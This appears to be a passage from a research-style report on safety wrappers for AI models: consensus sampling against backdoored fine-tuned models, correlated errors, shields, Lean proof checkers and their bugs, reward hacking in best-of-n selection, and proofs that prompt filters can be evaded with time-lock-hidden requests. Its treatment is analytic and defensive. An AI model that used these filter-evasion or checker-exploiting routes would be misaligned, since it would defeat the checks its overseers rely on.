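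The system also needs the models' output probabilities, which companies that rent out models often don't provide. Reasoning models make this harder because a vast number of chains of thought can lead to the same final answer, and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them.

### Tests on images and medical advice

Kalai and colleagues tested the method with an open image model and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a card number in each of its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the result is only weak evidence about groups of different models.

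Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Defense via Consensus*. They fine-tuned six copies of an open language model, five on harmful medical advice and one on sound advice, and ran consensus sampling with s = 1 and up to 20 rounds. The system answered only 89 of 320 medical requests (28%), and two of those answers (2.2%) were harmful. A single model trained on all six datasets answered every request, and 28 of its answers (8.8%) were harmful. In another experiment, the system abstained on all requests when two models had learned to begin every reply with different words.

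The choice of s strongly affected how often the system answered. In a group with three sound models and one harmful one, it answered two of 80 medical requests with s = 1 and 78 with s = 3, and one of those 78 answers was harmful. The sound models had all learned from the same data, so they overlapped unusually well. The system hardly ever answers if a developer sets s too low, but the guarantee no longer holds if s is too high.

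Narang and colleagues prefer to check for agreement at each token rather than over the whole answer. Their most cautious rule starts from the original model's probabilities and changes a token's probability only if every fine-tuned copy moved it in the same direction. With the six medical models, this rule answered all 320 requests and gave five harmful answers, while the original model gave three. Consensus sampling's safety theorem doesn't cover the token-level rule, but the rule seems far more practical for long text. A looser version, which needed only three of four models to support a token, gave harmful answers to 1, 13 and 36 of 80 requests when one, two and three models were harmful, respectively.

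### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It works like the original but keeps the rejected candidates. If all R rounds fail, it shortlists up to s candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance. It then returns the one with the largest total probability, summed over the k − s models that give that candidate the highest probability.

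The new bound on risk has an extra term:

q(U) ≤ R × μ(U) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ(U)

μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, and Z is the chance that a single round produces an accepted answer. (1 − Z)ᴿ is therefore the chance that every round fails, which is when the original method would abstain, and ρ(U) is the chance that the answer chosen from the rejects is harmful. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But in the paper's main experiments, the original method abstained 71.8% of the time, so the term could be large.

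| Outcome | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |

The successor gives four times as many answers from safe models as the original does, and about twice as many from unsafe ones. As a result, 83% of its answers come from safe models, compared with 72% for the original. When the unsafe models colluded, 32% of the successor's answers came from them. These figures are only a rough guide to real harm, because the researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering probabilities, and an answer from an unsafe model isn't always harmful.

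Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm an abstention does. For everyday questions, a refusal rate of 72% would make the system nearly useless. For code that may contain a deliberate backdoor, the extra answers are a concern because they are the ones on which the models agreed least. If the models didn't agree at all, the final rule may pick the most confident model's answer. A safer way to give the user an answer is to fall back on a trusted, weaker model, whose risk then replaces ρ(U) in the formula.

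### Do different models make different mistakes?

Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two or more models have one is 0.7%. If the flaws come from a shared source, such as the same contaminated training data, the chance can be as high as 5%, which is no better than using one model.

Different models share many ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between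 the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors was roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

Newer models have the same problem, although some pairs have it much less than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used a compression program to measure how different two models' writing was. The less the patterns in one model's text helped the program shorten the other's, the more different the pair. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar ones. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote didn't predict excess agreement. A developer could use the compression measure to choose models for a group, though nobody has yet shown that the resulting group performs better.

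These studies are strong evidence against relying on agreement to catch common misconceptions. If most of the models wrongly describe the same drug dose as safe, consensus sampling will return it. The studies are weaker evidence about sabotage, because two companies' models can share gaps in their knowledge without sharing a backdoor. To choose s, a developer would need to know how often separately built models share a hidden harmful aim, which is still unknown.

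### When does a vote beat the best model?

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k models as:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions.

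*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence reasoning (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence reasoning (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

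On all four tests, a developer would have done about as well or better by running the best model once, at a fraction of the cost. At least one of the 15 models got the law question right 98.4% of the time, but a vote can't identify which one. That would take a checker that recognises right answers.

Voting does much better in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four different models each answered the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition once, and their vote got 70.0% right. A vote over 32 answers from one model got 43.3%. Some of the gap may come from stronger models in the panel, but different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher when Liu held panel size and average accuracy fixed. He also found that voting doesn't beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel. But voting doesn't require the developer to know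 in advance which member is strongest.

The same budget could instead let one model think for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in which a model fails 16% of the time at first, and never less than 8% however long it thinks. If votes were independent, enough of them would bring the failure rate close to zero. But if the samples succeed or fail together in half of all cases, voting can't get the failure rate below half of 16%, or 8%, which is also the limit for longer thinking. A large vote does better than longer thinking only if the samples succeed or fail together in fewer than half of cases.

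Software is a promising case because a developer can pay for several versions once and run them many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write 48 programs from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Even so, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. A developer who could identify the best single program might not need the vote. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a clearer specification might prevent them for less money.

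A panel can also abstain unless its members agree. On a set of 500 maths problems, Liu's four models gave about 478 right answers and 22 wrong ones by voting. When the system answered only if all four agreed, it gave about 423 right answers and two wrong ones. Abstaining lost 55 right answers and prevented 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. On graduate-level science questions, even unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time.

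## Rules that can be checked exactly: shields and proof checkers

A panel of models can agree on a wrong answer because its members share a misconception. A program that tests an answer against an exact rule avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on any model's judgment. Not every rule is exact enough for a program to check, as the next section explains. When a rule is exact enough, a wrapper can enforce it with almost no loss of capability, and sometimes it makes the system more capable. The two best-studied examples are shields, which restrict the actions of a learning agent, and proof checkers, which test mathematical proofs.

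### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. While learning, it will also try dangerous actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, prevent this with a program called a shield. An engineer writes a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can behave, and an algorithm computes in advance which actions to forbid in each situation.

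The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. The environment may do anything the model allows, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. A state is "winning" if the agent can keep obeying the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another winning state. A car driving towards a cliff leaves the winning states once its brakes can no longer stop it before the edge, so the shield has to act before then.

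One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre drains out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

If the controller opens the valve when the tank holds x litres, the tank could gain 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing drains. The shield therefore allows opening only if x + 6 < 100, which in whole litres means a level of 93 or less. If the controller closes the valve, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield allows closing only if x − 3 > 0, which means a level of at least 4. The shield also forces a switch when the tank is about to overflow or run dry. Otherwise, the controller is free to save energy in any way.

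A simpler monitor that blocked only the action that breaks the rule would let the controller open the valve at 96 litres. Opening it doesn't break the rule immediately, but the valve then has to stay open while up to 6 more litres arrive.

### What the shield gives up

Take any policy that obeys the rule however the environment behaves within the model. It can never choose an action that the shield forbids, because after such an action the environment could force a violation. The shield therefore never interferes with that policy, and the best safe policy is still available. If the rule and the model are both right:

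loss = reward of the best policy − reward of the best safe policy

If switching the valve every second would save 5% of the energy, the owner gives up that 5% in exchange for a valve that lasts longer. The shield causes no further loss from false positives.

The result depends on the model. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres is safe because the tank can reach only 99.5, but a shield built for 2 litres per second still forbids it. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at the permitted level of 93 could bring the tank to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only in the sense that each forbidden action would risk a violation in some environment that fits the model, and the real environment may be milder.

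Their shield also forbids an action if it carries any risk, however small. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead allows violations up to a chosen probability. It proves that the policies inside the shield respect that limit and that the best of them earns nearly as much reward as any safe policy could. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves similar guarantees for shields built from an estimated model. Guarantees are harder to prove if the agent has to learn the model as it goes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that safety and exploration then conflict, since an agent can't learn what an action does if the shield never lets it try.

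### Agents that learned faster with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in every case where they report the time. In all five tests, the best shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most they learned faster.

The simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and didn't change the score.

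On the smaller grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or lingering on a bomb. An unshielded robot given large penalties for unsafe moves did worse than a shielded one and never reached the maximum score. On the larger grid, the robot found the best route only when it gave the shield a ranked list of three moves and the shield carried out the first safe one without penalising the robot for the others. When the robot proposed only one move, or was penalised, it settled on a worse route.

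Shielded agents probably learn faster partly because they don't waste attempts on crashes. In the grid worlds, they could also update their estimates for up to four actions at once when the shield rejected a move. But the shield is built from a model of the environment that the unshielded agent never receives, so some of the gain comes from extra information. An unshielded agent that could plan with the same model might learn as fast.

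The faster learning also occurs only during training, so a wrapper can't provide it for a finished model. A shield can still correct the actions of an agent whose policy is fixed, but then it can only prevent violations. That may be enough to improve results if violations spoil the task.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports such a case with language-model agents that use software tools. Fixed rules checked each action before it ran, and agents completed more tasks with the rules than without them. A forbidden action could silently corrupt the records the agent was working on, and the agent could then no longer complete the task correctly.

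*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) found the opposite pattern with a small model of 3 billion parameters. Its shield refused 2.4 tool calls per episode when the agent was under attack and 4.6 when it wasn't, so most refusals occurred during harmless work. Each condition had only 12 episodes, and a stronger model might have chosen better calls. In a second experiment, with a simple program in place of the language model, the shield typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

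Like CaMeL's policies, these rules apply to tool calls, so they are only a rough substitute for rules about harm. Nobody has a model of an office or the internet as accurate as the model of the water tank, so a shield in those settings will tend to forbid too much or too little.

### Proof checkers around a language model

Checking a mathematical proof requires only the rules of logic, not a model of the environment. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before it. The check is the same whether the author is a professor or a language model that often makes things up.

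A model can therefore produce work that would be useless without a checker. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of code, more than any team of reviewers could read. Even a very careful author would have made mistakes in a text that long.

The kernel also helps the model search for a proof, because each failed attempt produces an error message. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps on 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly university courses. In each task, experts have written the theorem in Lean, and an agent has to turn an ordinary written proof into a Lean proof. The agent usually also has to build missing definitions and intermediate results.

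OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill when it worked as an agent with all its tools. It solved six when it had to write the whole proof in one reply without tools. The researchers then removed individual tools from the agent on a sample of 72 tasks. Two of the tools give feedback from Lean, one by testing fragments of code and the other by compiling the whole project.

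| Tools available | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No fragment tester | 45 | 36 |
| No project compiler | 39 | 24 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

With either source of feedback alone, Sol solved most of the tasks it could solve, but with neither it solved only about a tenth as many. Every run had the same limit of $200 per task, so the gain didn't come from a larger budget. This is the clearest case in this report of a wrapper that makes a system both more reliable and more capable.

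The benchmark favours the checker in one respect, because only a valid Lean proof counts as success. Without feedback, a model that understands the mathematics may still fail because it gets a name or a bracket wrong. *MathAdv* (2026) finds that Lean's messages are most effective at repairing such local errors and don't reliably fix a proof with the wrong strategy. Arnal and colleagues gave their agents a written proof to follow, so the agents needed less help with strategy.

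The effect was smaller on shorter problems in *OProver* (2026), a system that writes a set of candidate proofs and revises them over several rounds using messages from the Lean proof checker. Without the later rounds, its score fell from 93.3% to 88.4% on the MiniF2F benchmark and from 22.8% to 16.5% on a set of olympiad problems. Some of the loss may have come from making fewer attempts. The test removed the checker's feedback, but the checker still picked out any correct proof among the 32 first-round candidates.

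### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, attempts are independent, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with p = 0.1 gets nine out of ten attempts wrong, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with 50. Making 50 attempts takes 50 times the computation of making one.

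An imperfect checker changes this. If it passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the retry formula from the start of this report gives the share of accepted answers that are right:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.05, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. Making more attempts raises the chance that something passes but doesn't change this share.

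| Attempts | Perfect checker: right | Imperfect checker: right | Imperfect checker: wrong | Imperfect checker: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 31.0% | Under 0.1% |

With few attempts, the two checkers find right answers at nearly the same rate. But by 50 attempts, the system with the imperfect checker gives a wrong answer almost a third of the time. Rejecting right answers does much less damage, since the model can try again. If a checker accepted half of the right answers (t = 0.5) and none of the wrong ones (f = 0), every accepted answer would still be right, and the system would need about twice as many attempts.

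Attempts also aren't independent in practice, because some problems are much harder than others. A checker can find a right answer among many attempts only if the model sometimes produces one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small open model that solves 27% of competition maths problems on an average attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The effect is even stronger in GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs on the 72 Lean tasks. Each run solved about 60% of the tasks. Three independent runs would have solved about 67 tasks between them, but the actual runs solved 45.

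A checker can make results worse when there are no further attempts. Iyengar checked recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, using a language model's estimate of whether each repair was right. With one attempt per task, submitting every repair resolved 32.5% of the tasks, while submitting only those the checker passed resolved 25.1%. As with any veto, that loss may be worth accepting where wrong repairs do a lot of harm.

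### Weak software tests

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unit tests are exact, but they check only that the program works on those inputs, so a program that fails on an untested input can still pass.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences by using a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when weaker models had written them. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

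Iyengar's results on the same kind of test seem to contradict this, because wrong programs from the weakest of 17 models passed only 1.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a weak model writes far more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%. Then 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015)), against 97% for the strong model (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.31)). But a developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old tests should expect a larger share of the new model's errors to get through.

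Extra attempts can also lower the quality of the system's output. Suppose a model solves easy problems half the time and hard ones 1% of the time, and 5% of wrong programs pass the tests. Programs that pass are correct 95% of the time on easy problems and 17% of the time on hard ones. With one attempt, the system seldom delivers anything for a hard problem. After 50 attempts, it delivers a program for 95% of the hard problems, and most of those programs are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

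Using several language models as judges doesn't necessarily help either. On one set of maths problems in Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed the final results. On graduate-level science questions, where wrong answers were less convincing, the same change improved results by up to 4.8 points.

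### Picking the highest score

Many tasks have no pass-or-fail test. A common substitute is a reward model, which is trained to predict how people would rate an answer. In best-of-n selection, the base model writes n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest.

The highest-scoring answer may exploit a flaw in the reward model. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but score higher than any good answer, perhaps because they are long and confident. With four samples, the system picks a bad answer about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). With 100 samples it picks one 63% of the time, and with 500 almost always. More samples improve results at first, because the system has more good answers to choose from, but eventually make them worse, because the samples usually include a bad answer that outscores the good ones.

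*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. It proposes limiting how hard the system optimises the score. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school-level maths problems rose and then fell as n grew, but it kept improving with the paper's pessimistic adjustment to the score.

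A scorer that works well in one field can fail in another. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of judges and reward models gave 86% to 93% accuracy on maths problems. On graduate-level science questions it gave about 43%, worse than using a single judge.

### When the proof checker has a bug

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs, so its f isn't exactly zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers released a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. The false proof had also passed an older version of Nanoda, an independently written checker, because of a different bug that Nanoda's developers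 had already fixed.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura makes the stronger argument, replying in effect that getting an invalid proof past both checkers took two separate bugs, so a second checker still helps if people keep it up to date.

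Under the formula, even a tiny f matters for famous problems. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a real proof and the same chance of finding a bug that lets a false proof through, half of the accepted proofs will be false. If a conjecture is true, every accepted disproof relies on a bug.

Lean's developers have since made the checkers much stronger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Lean's main library, so the extra safety doesn't slow it down. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also made a version in another programming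 language.

Other ways to get around the kernel are easier to spot. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short false proof by using an option that makes Lean rely on its compiler as well as its kernel. The option adds an assumption, which appears when Lean lists the assumptions behind the proof. Arnal and colleagues accept only proofs that use approved assumptions. They also recheck every solution in a fresh copy of the task, so that a model can't succeed by redefining the objects in the theorem.

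Joachim Breitner, who supervised con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. That is reassuring, but more capable agents will be better at finding bugs, and training that rewards accepted proofs would reward exploiting them.

### The right answer to the wrong question

A perfect checker still enforces only the rule it is given. The water tank's rule doesn't cover how much hot water a household needs. If a nearly empty tank used the least energy, the shield would let the controller keep it at about 5 litres, and the household would run out of hot water. The engineer can add a minimum of 40 litres, which the shield will also enforce, but someone has to notice first that the rule lacks one.

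Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most readers. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are the dangerous ones, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong.

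Sometimes the formal theorem covers less than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code that Xena counts as theorems. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these papers, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that the main result has been checked.

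Automatic translation into Lean can make this harder to notice. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out that a tool can raise the share of translated statements that compile while adding statements that compile but change the original meaning. Compiling is an imperfect check on meaning, so selecting for it has the same weakness as selecting for passed unit tests.

How much people still have to check depends on the length of the statement, including its definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the essential definitions for that theorem take about 5,600 lines. According to the Xena post, its writer hadn't met anyone who had checked them all carefully, and the best evidence that they were right was that the theorem turned out to be provable.

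The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. The AI-written proof that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 had 17 million lines, but experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis as part of Lean's main library. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that the proof was of exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. The community certified the result within about a day, without anyone having to read the proof.

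A Lean proof can establish a theorem even if the accompanying written proof has a mistake. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs the result, but a student who wants to learn why the result holds will read the written proof, which Lean hasn't checked.

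## Two proofs that no filter can be perfect

A proof checker can be exact because logic defines what counts as a valid step. No equally precise rule determines whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, so developers rely on trained classifiers, which make mistakes. Two groups of researchers have proved that better engineering can't remove all of these mistakes. The first proof concerns filters that run much faster than the model they protect, and the second concerns rules that no computer program can apply correctly in every case. Neither proof shows that a filter must make a model less useful.

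### A message that takes time to open

The first proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares it to a box that nobody can open before a certain time.

In the best-known version, from 1996, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is:

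r^(2ᵗ) mod n

To find it, the receiver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this on the result until they have squared t times. As far as anyone knows, each squaring has to wait for the one before it, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The sender knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

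For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The receiver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. The shortcut saves little work with ten squarings, but nearly all of it with ten billion. Anyone can factor 77, but cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer can factor n when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

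### Why a fast filter can't catch everything

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that puts a prompt filter in front of a powerful model it doesn't trust. While training the filter, the company can try prompts on the model but can't look inside it. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model.

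One proof shows that for some models no such filter works. It starts with any language model and constructs an altered version that behaves exactly like the original on nearly all ordinary prompts. But if an ordinary-looking prompt contains a request hidden in a time-lock puzzle, the altered model solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell that prompt from a harmless one.

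The filter therefore has to treat ordinary prompts and hidden requests almost alike. If it blocks 0.05% of ordinary prompts, it stops only about 0.05% of the hidden requests. To stop 95% of the hidden requests, it would have to block about 95% of ordinary prompts. Better training data wouldn't help a filter of the same speed.

"Much faster" here means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and ε is some number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle of a trillion steps would defeat filters that run for well under a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always takes a hundredth of the model's time, because t/100 eventually outgrows t^ε.

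The proof also needs these premises:

- Repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. Nobody has proved this, though decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer would break this puzzle. Cryptographers have designed others that might survive one, but Ball and colleagues haven't extended their proof to those.
- Someone has built the model to look for puzzles and solve them.
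- The filter can't see the model's internal workings.
- Ordinary prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden puzzle.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived, but say cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw previously considered a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have since got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by exploiting the difference in ability between filter and model. The companies may be able to fix this with a somewhat more capable filter, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

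Two further theorems apply even to filters slower than the model, but they make the stronger assumption that the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter with a practical running time can spot the hidden requests. A saboteur could build such a model. Another theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts, provided a hidden watermark in the text can survive the rewriting.

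### Filters that read the answer

An output filter has an advantage over a prompt filter because a readable answer to a request for weapon instructions will contain those instructions, however well the request was hidden. Ball and colleagues agree that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about outputs covers cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

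They prove that for any model there is a second model, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. The proof puts a time-lock puzzle in the answer, and this one is too hard for any feasible computation to solve. A "harmfulness oracle" judges the answer by what is inside the puzzle. The oracle represents whether the answer turns out to be harmful once somebody has acted on it, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it.

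This theorem is less worrying for misuse than it sounds. A poisoner can use a recipe locked inside an otherwise unsolvable puzzle only if the poisoner and the model share a secret that opens it. The theorem applies to harm that appears only later and that nobody could have found in the text, which a human reviewer would be no better at catching than the filter.

Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, so filters outside a model can't make it safe. Greg Gluch, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that people definitely can't align a model from outside without understanding its insides. He is right if the aim is a guarantee, because a company that can't inspect a model can't rule out that it is one of the specially built models. But the theorems show only that such models exist, so a filter may still work well on the model the company actually has.

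### Rules that no program can apply

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) remove the limit on the filter's running time and require only that it always finishes. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can output any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can take any text and always finish with the right answer about whether the policy forbids it.

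A ban on listed phrases is decidable, since a program can search for them, but rules about what a text does are often undecidable. Suppose the policy forbids programs that would delete the user's files, and a model writes a program that looks for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and deletes the files if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, the filter has to determine whether such a number exists.

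The same trick works with any program P. Someone can write a second program that runs P and deletes the files if P finishes. An exact filter would then reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for false statements of arithmetic and for messages that would cause harm by instructing an idealised reader who carries out any instructions perfectly. They add that the last result is not a theorem about persuading people.

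To prove the main theorem, first suppose that the policy is decidable. Then the program that decides it can serve as the exact filter. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w. They run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed in turn until it produces w, which it eventually will because it can produce any text. Then they give the filter that prompt and w. The filter's verdict is the answer, so the policy is decidable.

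Every filter makes infinitely many errors if the policy is undecidable. If a filter made only finitely many, someone could add a list of them, reverse the verdict on each, and have an exact filter, which an undecidable policy can't have. A filter that blocks everything forbidden can err only by blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves much the same about guardrails that stand between an agent and a computer. It adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

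### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose a model writes a text of length k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and a filter makes mistakes only on texts longer than 30 characters. There are infinitely many such texts, but the model produces them less than once in a billion outputs.

Amer and colleagues show that something similar is possible for every policy. For any tolerance δ, some finite list of texts accounts for more than 1 − δ of everything the model produces. A filter could store the right verdict on each text in the list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would block a permitted one less than δ of the time. With δ = 0.0005, it would wrongly block less than 0.05% of outputs, which is the share of traffic that Anthropic's production filter flagged. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on the average error.

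Nobody could compile such a list in practice, and if the policy is undecidable, no single method could produce the right verdicts for every possible list. So the argument shows only that undecidability doesn't rule out a good filter, not how to build one.

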